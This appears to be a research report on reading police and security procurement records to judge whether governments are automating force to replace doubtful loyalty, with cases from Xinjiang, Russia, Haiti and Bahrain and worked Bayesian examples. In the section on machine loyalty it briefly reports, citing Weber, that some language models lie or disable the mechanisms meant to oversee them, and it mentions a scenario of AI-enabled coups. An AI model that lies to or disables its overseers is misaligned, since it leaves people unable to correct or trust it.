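Web pages also disappear for routine reasons. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, from the Berlin research institute MERICS, describes a test of 3,863 links to official documents from 2021. Two years later, only 78 percent still worked. Most of the failures came from redesigned or inaccessible websites, and someone had removed the document from a working site in only about 2 percent of cases. These routine failures don't explain the Xinjiang gap, because ChinaFile's notices all came from one national website, where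 a redesign would probably have affected every province alike. That would have reduced Xinjiang's total without changing its share.

Early copies of notices can help show whether a missing notice was deleted from the national website or never posted there. If a journalist saved a notice from that website in 2017 and it was gone by 2020, someone probably removed it. If the notice appeared only on a county's own website, ChinaFile would have missed it even if nobody had deleted anything.

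Kondi's 112,077 Xinjiang records cover purchases of every kind, so their number doesn't show that the region later became far more open. The closer match to ChinaFile's 176 is the 368 contracts that Kondi flagged as surveillance. Even these two figures are hard to compare, because they differ in what they count and which buyers they include, and Kondi's records begin in September 2020, a few months after ChinaFile's end.

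Police were the buyers in 55 of Kondi's flagged contracts over 56 months, or about one a month. ChinaFile's 176 notices over almost 16 years also average about one a month. The rates match partly by chance, since ChinaFile's list also included buyers other than the police, but they give no sign that Xinjiang's police became more open.

The choice of source could therefore have reversed a researcher's conclusion. On the national website, Xinjiang published only about an eighth as many surveillance notices per resident as China as a whole, so a researcher who used only that site might have thought the region was lightly watched. Zenz searched more widely and found 73 bids for re-education facilities alone.

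The gap is another reason for researchers to save documents as soon as they find them. Chinese law requires agencies to publish their bids, but according to The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022), the documents sit on scattered, hard-to-search pages that often vanish quickly and without warning. Attachments are especially worth saving. ChinaFile's *Xinjiang Shawan County Smart (Safe) Project Feasibility Study* preserves a study that police in one Xinjiang county attached to a notice in 2017. The study describes the technology in detail and explains why officials wanted it, information that a spreadsheet of titles and prices would have left out.

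### How a purchase can escape the record

Governments can exempt whole agencies from publishing procurement records. Interfax's *Five security, defense, and law enforcement agencies to do all procurement* reports that from 1 January 2022 Russia moved all purchases by five bodies to closed tenders, whether or not the purchases concerned security. The five included the Federal Security Service and the National Guard, a force whose duties include controlling protests. Transparency International Ukraine, which is openly hostile to the Russian government, notes that the military previously had to buy even its toilet paper at open auctions.

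China's rules on government information let citizens request documents from administrative bodies, but MERICS points out that they do not apply to Party organs. Many politics and law commissions, which are Party organs, have chosen to post tenders, but citizens can't use those rules to ask what else the commissions bought.

State companies can buy equipment on an agency's behalf. C4ADS found that China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary runs at least four data centres in the region and has contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps. If a police bureau rents computing power from such a company, the company buys the servers and only a fee appears in the bureau's accounts. Public-private partnerships have a similar effect, as Hikvision's did in Xinjiang.

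Subcontracting hides suppliers too. According to Abramsky's *San Diego's AI Battlefield Heats Up*, the city's police have a contract with Ubicquia for number-plate readers and "smart streetlights", and Ubicquia has subcontracted the installation to Flock Safety. Someone searching the city's direct contracts for Flock could miss the arrangement. Following a few large sellers is not enough either. Introvigne lists the three leading suppliers in the Xinjiang contracts that Kondi flagged, and together they won only 31 of the 368.

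Equipment donated to the police needs no tender. In May 2023 the Los Angeles City Council voted to accept a robot dog worth about $278,000 that a private foundation was donating to the city's police. The vote was public, but a search of purchase contracts would not have found the donation. Leased equipment usually appears in the records, but as a service, like the facial-recognition engine in the Shenzhen police budget.

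When a project depends on a foreign loan, the lender receives some of the paperwork. Axios' *Scoop* (2019) describes how schools in Xinjiang sought surveillance equipment through a World Bank education loan. The documents ran to more than 8,000 pages. A Bank spokesperson told Axios (2019) that procurement documents from June 2017 had never been translated into English, so few of the people responsible for the loan could read them.

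One of the Bank's partner schools spent $30,000 on riot gear and tear-gas launchers in 2017. The Bank's spokesperson said there had been violent anti-government protests at the school in 2014. Few researchers looking for force-capable equipment would think to search a school's purchases.

When a government makes its own equipment, as India's Border Security Force does with tear gas, the records may show only materials and wages. If a police department's own programmers write its software, the records could show only their salaries.

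The last difficulty is vague or unfamiliar wording. Many of the notices ChinaFile collected list equipment without giving its purpose, and Hong Kong filed SmartView under "Computerisation". Officials also use slogans that an outsider would not think to search for, such as "Copper Ramparts, Iron Walls" and "North Desert Camel Bell Border Patrol Team", which Tatlow and Feng quote from Kondi's research. Other terms they quote are plain, such as "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm".

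### Changes in access since 2020

A record can also stay online but be inaccessible to foreign researchers. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites in November 2025. 91 percent opened normally from Shanghai, about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half from every other place tested.

Most of the access failures were probably not deliberate. About 40 percent of the sites timed out, which Brussee attributes mainly to poor connections deep inside China. Only about 8 percent clearly blocked visitors from the United States, and allowing for blocks that appeared as time-outs raises the estimate to 10.5 percent. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign visitors from its sites since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court has done so since September 2023. Some government sites in Tibet,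 Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia also block foreign visitors.

Company data also became harder to access at about the same time. *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules*, a May 2023 Reuters story carried by Kitco, reports that the databases Qichacha and Tianyancha had been closed to users outside China for at least several months. Beraja and colleagues had used Tianyancha to find facial-recognition firms, so a researcher abroad would now have trouble repeating their work. The Reuters story also reports limits on foreign use of China's main academic database from 1 April 2023. investingLive, citing The Wall Street Journal, lists procurement documents among the material that the authorities had restricted or cut off in the preceding months.

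Foreign research seems to have contributed to the restrictions. CSET noted that the Journal attributed them partly to American think-tank reports that had alarmed Beijing, and that the Journal mentioned CSET as one of the think tanks. Researchers who publish findings from open sources may therefore make later studies harder.

Some records remain available despite these restrictions. Kondi's Xinjiang records run to April 2025 and the Inner Mongolian ones to January 2026. Colleagues inside China could probably reach more, but MERICS warns that the amended Anti-Espionage Law appears to target people who get around the barriers. Evidence of how police use their equipment has also become scarcer, because courts published 63 percent fewer judgments in 2022 than in 2020.

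Purchases by Russia's National Guard disappeared from public records in January 2022. On 6 March, less than two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the government issued Resolution 301. FAS, Russia's antimonopoly service, cites the resolution as the basis for leaving certain purchases and suppliers' names off the official website.

State companies under sanctions could also seal their records. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) reported that their recorded procurement fell from 11.5 trillion roubles to 5.5 trillion in the statistics for the first half of the year. About half the data were unavailable, even to the finance ministry, and an analyst could have mistaken the drop for a collapse in buying.

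Since 1 January 2025 nobody has been able to download Russian procurement data in bulk, according to The Insider's *Russian government restricts public procurement data collection*. Users have to log in with a verified identity and explain why they want the information, and each request can cover only a single directory or document. Keyword searches like ChinaFile's need thousands of notices at once, so these restrictions could make them impractical even though many individual contracts remain public. A manager at a tender-support company said the authorities wanted to "keep track of who collects what data", which could also deter Russian researchers from requesting it.

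### Functions that arrive by update

Even a complete set of contracts would not show every change in what police equipment can do, because software updates can add functions after the purchase. Abramsky reports that many American contracts for number-plate readers and smart cameras let the company update the software without asking local authorities. A city might buy a camera that reads plates and later find that it can also search for a car by its colour or dents, with no new tender and possibly no new payment.

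Flock alone has 80,000 cameras in 6,000 communities, and one software update could in principle add a new function to all of them overnight. A researcher who used the contracts to date that function would then get the wrong date for every community.

San Diego has tried to deal with this by regulating the use of surveillance technology as well as its purchase. In 2016 the city signed contracts for more than 3,000 smart streetlights and plate readers but did not tell the public about them for three years. Under an ordinance passed in 2022, the police must now say how they will use a surveillance technology, submit an impact report and get formal approval. These documents can reveal functions that aren't in the contract. They are less useful if officials treat an update as part of an already approved technology.

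The end of a contract can also mislead, because the equipment may keep running. San Diego let its streetlight contract lapse in 2022, but council member Sean Elo-Rivera says the company at first refused to turn the cameras off. Flock says its cameras stop sending images to its servers when a city cancels, though they may still be capturing them.

These examples all involve sensing systems, but the same gap would matter much more for a robot that can use force. Suppose a police department buys a hundred robots with net launchers that fire only when an officer approves the shot. An update could remove the need for approval. The contract would still describe a robot under human control, even though officers could no longer refuse a shot.

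A software update cannot add a launcher to a robot or automate a trigger that an officer has to pull by hand. Analysts can therefore use the hardware to work out the most that software could later do. A launcher with an electronic trigger, a camera and an onboard computer deserves attention even if its manual requires an officer's approval, because new software alone could make it fire by itself.

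### Whether disappearing records are a warning

A ruler who planned to replace the police with machines would have good reason to hide the purchases, but governments hide purchases for many other reasons, and war and sanctions are two of the most common. In November 2017, long before the full-scale war in Ukraine, Meduza (2017) reported that Russian state companies could delay publishing the names of their suppliers. Sources close to two of the companies said that publishing the names would reveal how the companies were getting around Western sanctions.

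Before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's customs service classified only data on military goods, aircraft and nuclear materials. Afterwards, it also withheld data on ordinary trade. According to an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2022), this wider secrecy helped conceal how badly Russian manufacturers needed foreign parts. Missing figures on car components, for example, are not evidence of a plan to automate the riot police.

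An invented example shows how much the value of hidden police purchases as evidence depends on the circumstances. Suppose 90 percent of governments planning to replace their police would hide these purchases. If 20 percent of other governments hide them in peacetime, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and an analyst who began with a 5 percent suspicion should raise it to about 19 percent. If 70 percent of other governments hide them during a war, the ratio is about 1.3, and the suspicion should rise only to about 6 percent.

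The National Guard's exemption is harder to dismiss, because the government announced it in November 2021, before the invasion and the sanctions that followed, and because Russian protesters were likely to face the Guard. The Kremlin's spokesman told TASS that the Guard and the Federal Guard Service, which protects officials, dealt with state secrets. The government may also have been preparing for war, and it had exempted the Defence Ministry and two intelligence agencies some years before. Above all, the order covered all purchases, from weapons to stationery, so it doesn't show what the Guard was buying. A ruler who depended on the Guard's loyalty would have as much reason to hide its purchases as one who wanted to replace it.

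Xinjiang's missing procurement notices are weak evidence of automation for a similar reason. If officials deleted them after press coverage, they were probably trying to prevent further exposure of a system that employed tens of thousands of people.

Selective removal is more informative. MERICS found that at least three local governments in Xinjiang (Hotan, Hami and Tacheng) took down reports containing population data, which foreign researchers had used as evidence of abuses, then reposted them without the sensitive sections. A website redesign could not explain those cuts. If a province kept publishing its camera contracts but removed those for automatic launchers, the removal would be worth investigating. It would show what officials wanted to hide, though still not whether they feared foreign criticism or their own police.

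### Filling the gaps

Companies and agencies rarely hide every trace of a project. A Hikvision job advertisement for a "safe city" design engineer exposed the company's work in Xinjiang, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities*. Hikvision deleted the advertisement, and then every listing for its Urumqi office, but an archived copy of the advertisement survived. Job advertisements for robot technicians or remote operators could similarly reveal a secret purchase, and would give some idea of how many people were still needed to run the machines.

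Satellite images are most useful for confirming that buildings exist, as with the camp in Konasheher, but they can't show what software a detention centre's cameras run. Researchers can sometimes learn that by examining the software itself. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that connects Xinjiang's police to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to see how the surveillance worked in practice. Anyone who obtained versions of such an app from before and after an update could compare them and find functions that no tender had mentioned.

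Leaks can reveal what people knew, which purchase records seldom do. Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) describes a recording of a private company meeting. The recording indicates that Hikvision had known since at least 2020 that some of its police contracts in Xinjiang were a "problem" because their wording targeted Uyghurs as a group. But leaks depend on chance, and the leaker chooses what outsiders see.

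Machines need batteries, repairs and software licences for years after they are bought, so a department that hid the original purchase has to hide the later ones too. San Diego's current streetlight contract runs for five years, but the council has to approve the funding annually, and each approval creates a new public record.

Sellers' filings are most useful alongside the buyer's documents. In an investigation carried by Stars and Stripes (2022), The Washington Post compared hundreds of Chinese bidding documents and contracts with company filings. It found that Chinese agencies were collecting information on foreign targets on Twitter and Facebook, using software developed to monitor domestic opinion.

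Researchers can also use two independent sources to estimate roughly how much is missing. Suppose they find tender notices for rooftop launchers at 60 sites in a province. Photographs separately identify launchers at 20 sites, five of which match a notice. The notices then seem to cover about a quarter of the launcher sites, which implies a total of about 240. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

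The estimate is reliable only if a site's chance of appearing in a photograph does not depend on whether it appears in a notice. Police who keep a site out of the procurement records may well keep photographers away from it too. In that case the true total would be higher than 240, and the sites missing from both sources would probably be the most sensitive ones.

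## Purchase patterns that would separate replacing loyalty from routine modernisation

Even if researchers can identify most of what a police force has bought, they still have to work out why it bought them. One way is to look for purchases that a government trying to replace disloyal police would probably make and that other governments rarely make.

The table lists eight proposed signs, which have not been validated. To validate them, researchers would need a group of governments known to have automated force because they doubted the loyalty of their police or soldiers, and there is no confirmed case so far.

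| Proposed sign | How routine modernisation could produce it | Record most likely to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Force-capable systems | Police want to keep officers away from stones and knives | Award notices, attachments and manuals |
| Specifications that drop human authorisation | An attack may be too fast for an operator, or a radio link may fail | Tender attachments, manuals and software contracts |
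| Control held by the ruler's office or guard | The guard has a palace to protect, or a central office buys for everyone | Buyer and delivery address in award notices |
| A real fall in line units | Budgets are tight, or officers retire and nobody applies | Final accounts, pension contributions and job notices |
| Quantities and spare parts for sustained mass use | Large orders are cheaper, and old stock expires | Tenders, customs data and maintenance contracts |
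| Purchases soon after forces refused orders | The unrest itself creates a need for equipment | Dates of tenders, compared with news reports |
| Tools that let superiors lock officers out | Police want to protect data and disable stolen equipment | Technical specifications and manuals |
| Operators drawn from outsiders or contractors | Nobody on the staff can operate the new machines | Service contracts, job notices and export licences |

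### Force and the approval to use it

Buying a system that can use force is stronger evidence that a state is replacing its officers' loyalty than buying any number of cameras, because such a system could clear a square that officers refused to clear. However, police chiefs who trust their officers may buy one too.

China's police robots apparently had little power of this kind until recently. Weber (2025) wrote in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that they could identify suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone, and that the police followed the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Weber expected robots to start arresting dissidents. The net-launching robot dog shown at Lianyungang eleven months later suggests that these limits were already loosening, if it works as advertised.

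Some systems could take over work from line units without using force, and an analyst who searched only for weapons would miss their purchase. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as recommend them. In a hypothetical example from Weber, a police officer tells such a system to make sure a protest does not happen again. The system identifies the protesters, blocks them from public transport for two days and keeps their cars within set limits. It isn't force-capable, because it restrains nobody physically, but no officer has to visit the protesters. People still approve the crucial decisions in Wuyishan and Yichang, the first two cities Lenovo chose.

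Dropping human authorisation is a more specific sign of replacing loyalty than buying an armed machine. Police who only want to stay out of range of stones can still approve the use of force from behind a wall. There can be innocent reasons to remove the approval step, since someone with a knife can cross a room before an operator reacts, so an analyst should check which uses of force no longer need approval. Firing on a crowd without approval is much harder to justify, because a crowd usually gathers slowly enough for an officer to decide.

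Tender attachments are the best place to look, and researchers could read them much as Probasco and colleagues read the Chinese army's requests.

Official promises of human control are a poor substitute for the specification. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the Chinese army's official newspaper. The number stating that human commanders keep final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number covering AI rose from 967 to 2,513. If the first group falls entirely within the second, its share of AI coverage rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent.

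Lim treats the statements as a position the army has committed itself to, not as evidence of what officers believe. If an army tender for armed robots left out the promised approval, it would be better evidence of the army's plans than the newspaper.

### Who holds the controls

Replacing police with machines does little to reduce a ruler's dependence on loyalty if a disloyal police chief controls the machines. A ruler trying to reduce that dependence would want the machines under the presidential office or a personal guard.

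Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how a government might reach this point without planning a coup. In its scenario, military officials facing a rival power buy robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on which comes first. The purchase would look like an ordinary response to a foreign threat. Forethought proposes that government contracts should require AI systems to follow the law. An analyst could look for such a clause, but its absence would mean little until most contracts had one.

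Several of these signs have appeared together in Haiti, probably for a different reason. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created a task force that attacks gangs with explosive drones, supported by Vectus Global, a private military company led by Erik Prince, the former head of the security contractor Blackwater. According to data reviewed by Human Rights Watch and quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026), the drones killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations between March 2025 and January 2026. At least 60 of the dead, including 17 children, were reportedly not gang members.

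Fortune (2025) reported that the task force has worked outside the oversight of the Haitian National Police. The country's new police chief had been involved in the task force and had once headed security at the National Palace.

Although the combination of lethal machines, hired operators and control by the head of government looks alarming, the prime minister had an obvious reason to want armed drones even if every police officer was loyal. Gangs controlled about 90 percent of the capital, and in August 2025 the UN-backed force sent to help had only 991 of its planned 2,500 people.

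The drones have also supported the police instead of replacing them. A task force member said the police could now clear neighbourhoods, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Small Wars Journal quotes research describing officers going door to door with support from explosive drones.

This makes replacement a poor explanation of what has happened so far, although a prime minister could later send such a unit against other opponents. The government had not told international bodies the task force's mandate or membership, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. The best evidence of the arrangement came from the exporting country, whose ambassador confirmed the contract with Vectus and an American export licence.

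Superiors can also gain control through lock-out tools, which let them remotely disable an officer's weapon, vehicle or computer account. A ruler who feared a mutiny would want these tools, but so would a police force that had lost equipment to thieves.

*Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes a 2018 handbook with screenshots of a police system in Hunan province. An officer with a login and the right permissions could look up a person's hotel stays, calls and bank records without a court order. Whoever grants those permissions can presumably withdraw them, but almost any secure database works this way, so this is not evidence that the police doubted their own officers. A switch that let the presidential guard disable every armoured vehicle in the police force at once would be stronger evidence, because it would be much harder to explain as a precaution against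 theft.

Lock-out tools can stop officers from turning their weapons on a ruler, but they can't make them fire on a crowd. The tools therefore matter most when the ruler also has machines that work without those officers.

Rulers who doubt the loyalty of local people can also hire foreigners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government cannot do too much harm to the groups that supply its security forces. Recruiting abroad weakens this restraint. Black (2011) reported in The Guardian that many of Bahrain's security personnel came from countries such as Jordan, Pakistan and Yemen. The ruling family is Sunni, while most Bahrainis are Shia, and the government had made a concerted effort to recruit foreign Sunnis, partly to change the country's religious balance.

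Job notices give more detail. In March 2011, a few weeks after mass protests began, a delegation from Bahrain's National Guard was due to visit Pakistan to hire anti-riot instructors, military police and security guards, as well as cooks and waiters, according to The Express Tribune.

Bahrain's recruitment of foreigners looks like a way to secure loyalty without automation, so foreign recruits alone are not a sign that machines are replacing anyone. They become relevant if they operate the machines. Even then, a police force buying its first armed drones might hire the manufacturer's staff because nobody else could fly them. That explanation fits a one-year contract that includes training for local officers much better than one the government keeps renewing.

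### Quantities, staffing and timing

Bahrain also provides an example of buying for sustained mass use. Bahrain Watch's *Bahrain Government Apparently Intends to Stockpile More Tear Gas Canisters* (2013) published a leaked document, apparently an Interior Ministry tender, for 1.6 million tear-gas canisters and 90,000 grenades. That is about 1.2 canisters per person, based on HuffPost's population figure of 1.3 million. According to The Peninsula, the government replied that its police used tear gas appropriately and lawfully.

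An order of this size suggests that the ministry expected to use a lot of gas. But if officers were going to fire it by hand, the ministry was also relying on them to obey orders thousands of times. Large quantities suggest that the state is replacing loyalty only when the ammunition is for machines. Suppose each of the forty rooftop launchers imagined earlier holds 12 cartridges. An order for 500 cartridges would fill them once, with a few to spare for testing. An order for 50,000 would fill them about a hundred times, and spare motors and batteries on the same scale would make it more likely that the police planned to use the launchers regularly.

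A fall in line units is useful evidence only after an analyst has ruled out the kind of reclassification that made China's armed police seem to shrink. Staff shortages are another common explanation for such a fall. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) describes American police adopting AI amid chronic shortages, and cites a Police1 survey in which about 75 percent of officers said understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies.

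Falling crime could also justify fewer patrols. Ji Jing's article *AI-empowered safety* (2026), from the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025 and describes AI as a main cause of improving safety. One year's national total can't show whether AI caused the fall, but a police chief who believed it did would have an ordinary reason to hire fewer people.

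Police forces that buy the same machine can make different staffing decisions. A study led by Li Weiqing of the People's Public Security University of China found that robots could increase police patrol resources tenfold, according to the South China Morning Post. If so, a city with 100 patrol officers could keep them all and patrol ten times as much, or keep ten and patrol as much as before. Only the second choice would reduce line units, and even that would matter less than a cut in riot police. The number and performance of China's police robots are mostly classified, so an analyst might see the fall in staff but not what replaced the officers.

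Comparing the cost of robots with police pay may help to separate the motives. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate. Xinjiang's assistant police earned roughly $4 an hour, based on a 40-hour week. A government that replaced them with robots at that price would have a reason other than saving money, but that reason could still be routine, such as protecting officers or covering night shifts. The same estimate suggests that the cost of a robot could fall below $1 an hour. Saving money would then be a good explanation for even very large staff cuts, so the cuts would be weaker evidence that the government wanted to replace loyalty.

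The timing of purchases is hard to use as evidence for a different reason. A ruler whose forces have just refused an order has a strong reason to seek machines to replace them, but the cases that Croissant and colleagues studied suggest that few such rulers stay in power long enough to buy any. Researchers might learn more from smaller refusals, such as one police unit ignoring an order in one province, or from rulers who saw a neighbouring ruler lose power.

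Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after ordinary unrest, so a rise in purchases after police refuse orders is evidence of replacing loyalty only if it is larger than the rise after similar unrest in which the police obeyed. If a tender appears a week after a mutiny, officials had probably been preparing it for months, so its timing is weak evidence that the mutiny prompted it.

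In January 2026, China's Defence Ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the armed forces with substantial operational experience. Lim sees the purges and the army's growing interest in AI as responses to Xi Jinping's doubts about the army's competence. But the newspaper's coverage of AI had been growing for years before these investigations. Doubting that generals can win a war is also different from doubting that soldiers would fire on a crowd, so a purchase of command software in 2026 would be weak evidence of doubts about soldiers' loyalty.

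### A workaround for a divided bureaucracy

The main rival explanation for China's purchases is that its leaders want AI to coordinate a divided bureaucracy. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (RAND, 2026), Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei argue that Xi has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the agencies that carry out the work. They describe the Party's use of AI to manage these divisions as "a workaround, not a restructuring".

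This explanation fits much of the purchasing evidence. ChinaFile found thousands of agencies buying their own surveillance systems, and building a platform that lets leaders see information from all of them could be easier than merging the agencies.

Chinese officials have promoted digital systems as a way to get departments to share data. In a speech published in Legal Daily's *2026政法智能化建设技术装备及成果展经验分享摘编* (2026), Feng An, a senior legal affairs official in Sichuan province, said the province was building a digital platform because case data did not pass between departments. The platform combines records from police, prosecutors, courts and justice offices. NetAskari describes provincial police bureaus as "notoriously fragmented" and says officials promoted "smart policing" to make them combine and share their data.

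These systems also depend on many people. China Media Project examined patents for software that would warn of unrest. Much of the software's information would come from "grid workers", who are usually paid to watch a few streets and report problems through an app. One system, designed by the Fujian Police Academy, detects unusual crowds and alerts the police, who still have to deal with them.

Weber thinks the Party has a more ambitious aim, which is to replace the current costly, corrupt and labour-intensive surveillance state with one that needs little human participation, where AI works through drones, driverless vehicles and humanoid robots. If Weber is right, spending should move towards machines that act in the street and the number of line units should eventually fall, whereas if Rinaldi and Mei are right, most spending should go on connecting agencies that keep their staff. The purchases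 documented so far fit Rinaldi and Mei's account better, though most researchers searched only for surveillance equipment.

A purchase could be both routine modernisation and a way to replace loyalty. Weber explains that direct camera feeds stop local officials from playing down riots or exaggerating their successes. A leader who can't trust officials to report honestly has a loyalty problem, even if none of them would refuse to use force.

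The divisions may protect the leadership. Weber cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that the Party keeps several rival security agencies so that it never has to rely on just one. A platform that collected information from all of them could give leaders a fuller picture without making any one agency more powerful. Rinaldi and Mei warn that using AI may create new vulnerabilities. One could be that whoever took over the shared platform would gain more than by taking over any single agency.

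Analysts should therefore check whether later contracts let such a platform control machines. If it only displays video from ten agencies, the workaround explanation is enough. If the central office can also fire another agency's launchers, it can bypass that agency's consent, even if it bought the platform to share data.

### Whether machines only move the dependence elsewhere

A ruler who replaces police with robots still needs operators, engineers and suppliers, so automation may only change who is able to refuse. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It describes machine loyalty as "no loyalty at all", because an AI agent might turn against the government and nobody could try or imprison it. Weber also notes that some language models already lie or disable the mechanisms meant to oversee them.

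These warnings apply mainly to systems that plan and act for themselves. A rooftop launcher with a simple sensor can malfunction, but it has no aims of its own. Forethought argues instead that a leader could make an advanced AI workforce unwaveringly loyal. Both arguments are forecasts. Even if machines do exactly what their controllers want, the people controlling them can still refuse a leader's orders.

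How much this matters depends on how many of these people remain, how easily the ruler can select or replace them, and whether each of them can stop the system alone. Suppose a network of launchers has five technicians, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing on the day of a protest. If the network needs all five, there is a 41 percent chance that a refusal will stop it. If any one of them can run it alone, that chance falls to one in 100,000, because all five would have to refuse.

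Vetting the technicians also helps the ruler. If it reduced each person's chance of refusing to 1 percent, a network that needed all five would have only a 5 percent chance of failing. These figures are invented and assume that each technician decides independently. Five colleagues who share an office and hear the same news are quite likely to refuse together, so one in 100,000 is far too low an estimate of that chance for a real team. Even so, a ruler can train substitutes for five people much more easily than for a whole police force.

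Suppliers are harder to select, but their refusals usually take longer to have an effect. A foreign company that stops sending parts may ground a fleet of drones within months, but it can't immediately stop a loaded launcher from firing unless it can disable the launcher remotely. In Haiti, the task force operates with US approval and Vectus needs a US export licence, so the United States could probably make the programme much harder to continue. A ruler could reduce this dependence by stockpiling parts, using several suppliers or buying the right to maintain the software.

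A maintenance contract may state how many technicians it covers and whether the manufacturer can disable the equipment. Training contracts can show whether the police are preparing substitutes for those technicians. An order that gave the ruler's guard the software's source code and access keys would be a stronger warning than one that left the manufacturer in control of the same machines, although an ordinary police force might also want the code in case the manufacturer went bankrupt.

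### Working out the odds

None of these signs is conclusive, so an analyst has to combine them. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 2 percent is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio here compares two groups, governments that are replacing people whose loyalty they doubt and all other governments.

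The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2 percent of governments are replacing loyalty with machines. This is the base rate, meaning how common the practice is before an analyst considers evidence about a particular government.

| Evidence | Probability if replacing loyalty | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys cameras | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Buys force-capable systems | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
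| Ruler's guard controls them | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Has fewer line units | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |

A camera purchase multiplies the odds by only 1.06, which raises the probability from 2 percent to about 2.1 percent. The other three signs are much more informative. If, within each group of governments, the presence of one sign doesn't make the others more or less likely, their ratios can be multiplied, which gives 80. The odds become 80 to 49, a probability of about 62 percent.

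The same result is easier to see with 1,000 imaginary governments, of which 20 are replacing loyalty and 980 are not.

| What the analyst finds | Among the 20 | Among the 980 | Probability of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 19 | 882 | 2.1% |
| Force-capable systems only | 16 | 294 | 5.2% |
| All three other signs, independent | 4.8 | 2.9 | 62% |
| All three, with the last two linked | 4.8 | 7.4 | 40% |

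In the second row, "only" means that the analyst has not yet checked the other two signs. Governments that are replacing loyalty are much more likely to own force-capable systems, but other governments outnumber them so heavily that most owners of these systems are not replacing loyalty.

The last row deals with signs that share a cause. If a government moves a police unit into the presidential guard for administrative reasons, that single reorganisation gives the guard control of the unit's machines and also reduces the number of officers in the police accounts.

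If the two signs were independent, 1 percent of the governments that aren't replacing loyalty would show both, and the joint ratio would be 0.30 divided by 0.01, or 30. If reorganisations raise that share to 2.5 percent, the joint ratio is 12. Combined with the evidence from force-capable systems, a joint ratio of 12 gives odds of 32 to 49, or a probability of about 40 percent. Multiplying the two signs' separate ratios would count some of the same evidence twice.

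In Haiti, the drones and the outside operators are linked in a similar way, because the contract with Vectus provided both for the prime minister's task force. An analyst should not count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

The result also depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows. If only 0.2 percent of governments were replacing loyalty, a government showing the three independent signs would have about a 14 percent chance of being one of them. If 10 percent were, the chance would be 90 percent. An analyst who searches many countries should expect false alarms. With the linked figures, about 0.75 percent of governments that are not replacing loyalty would show all three signs, or roughly one in a survey of 180 countries.

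The likelihood ratios should change with a country's circumstances. With the figures above, Haiti's armed drones and the prime minister's control over them would give a probability of about 25 percent that the government has a loyalty motive. But a government that has lost most of its capital city to gangs is unusually likely to want armed drones under central control, whether or not it trusts its police. If such a government without a loyalty motive had an 80 percent chance of buying them and a 50 percent chance of putting them under the prime minister, the probability would fall to 2.4 percent.

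The absence of an expected sign is also evidence, provided the records would have shown it. Suppose that in another case an analyst has found that the ruler's guard controls force-capable systems, and so estimates a 25 percent chance that the government is replacing loyalty. Reliable accounts then show that line units have not shrunk. The probability of this finding is 0.5 if the government is replacing loyalty and 0.9 otherwise, so the estimate falls to about 15 percent. If the government has instead stopped publishing its staff figures, the estimate should stay close to 25 percent unless the analyst has reason to think that governments replacing their police are more likely to hide those figures.
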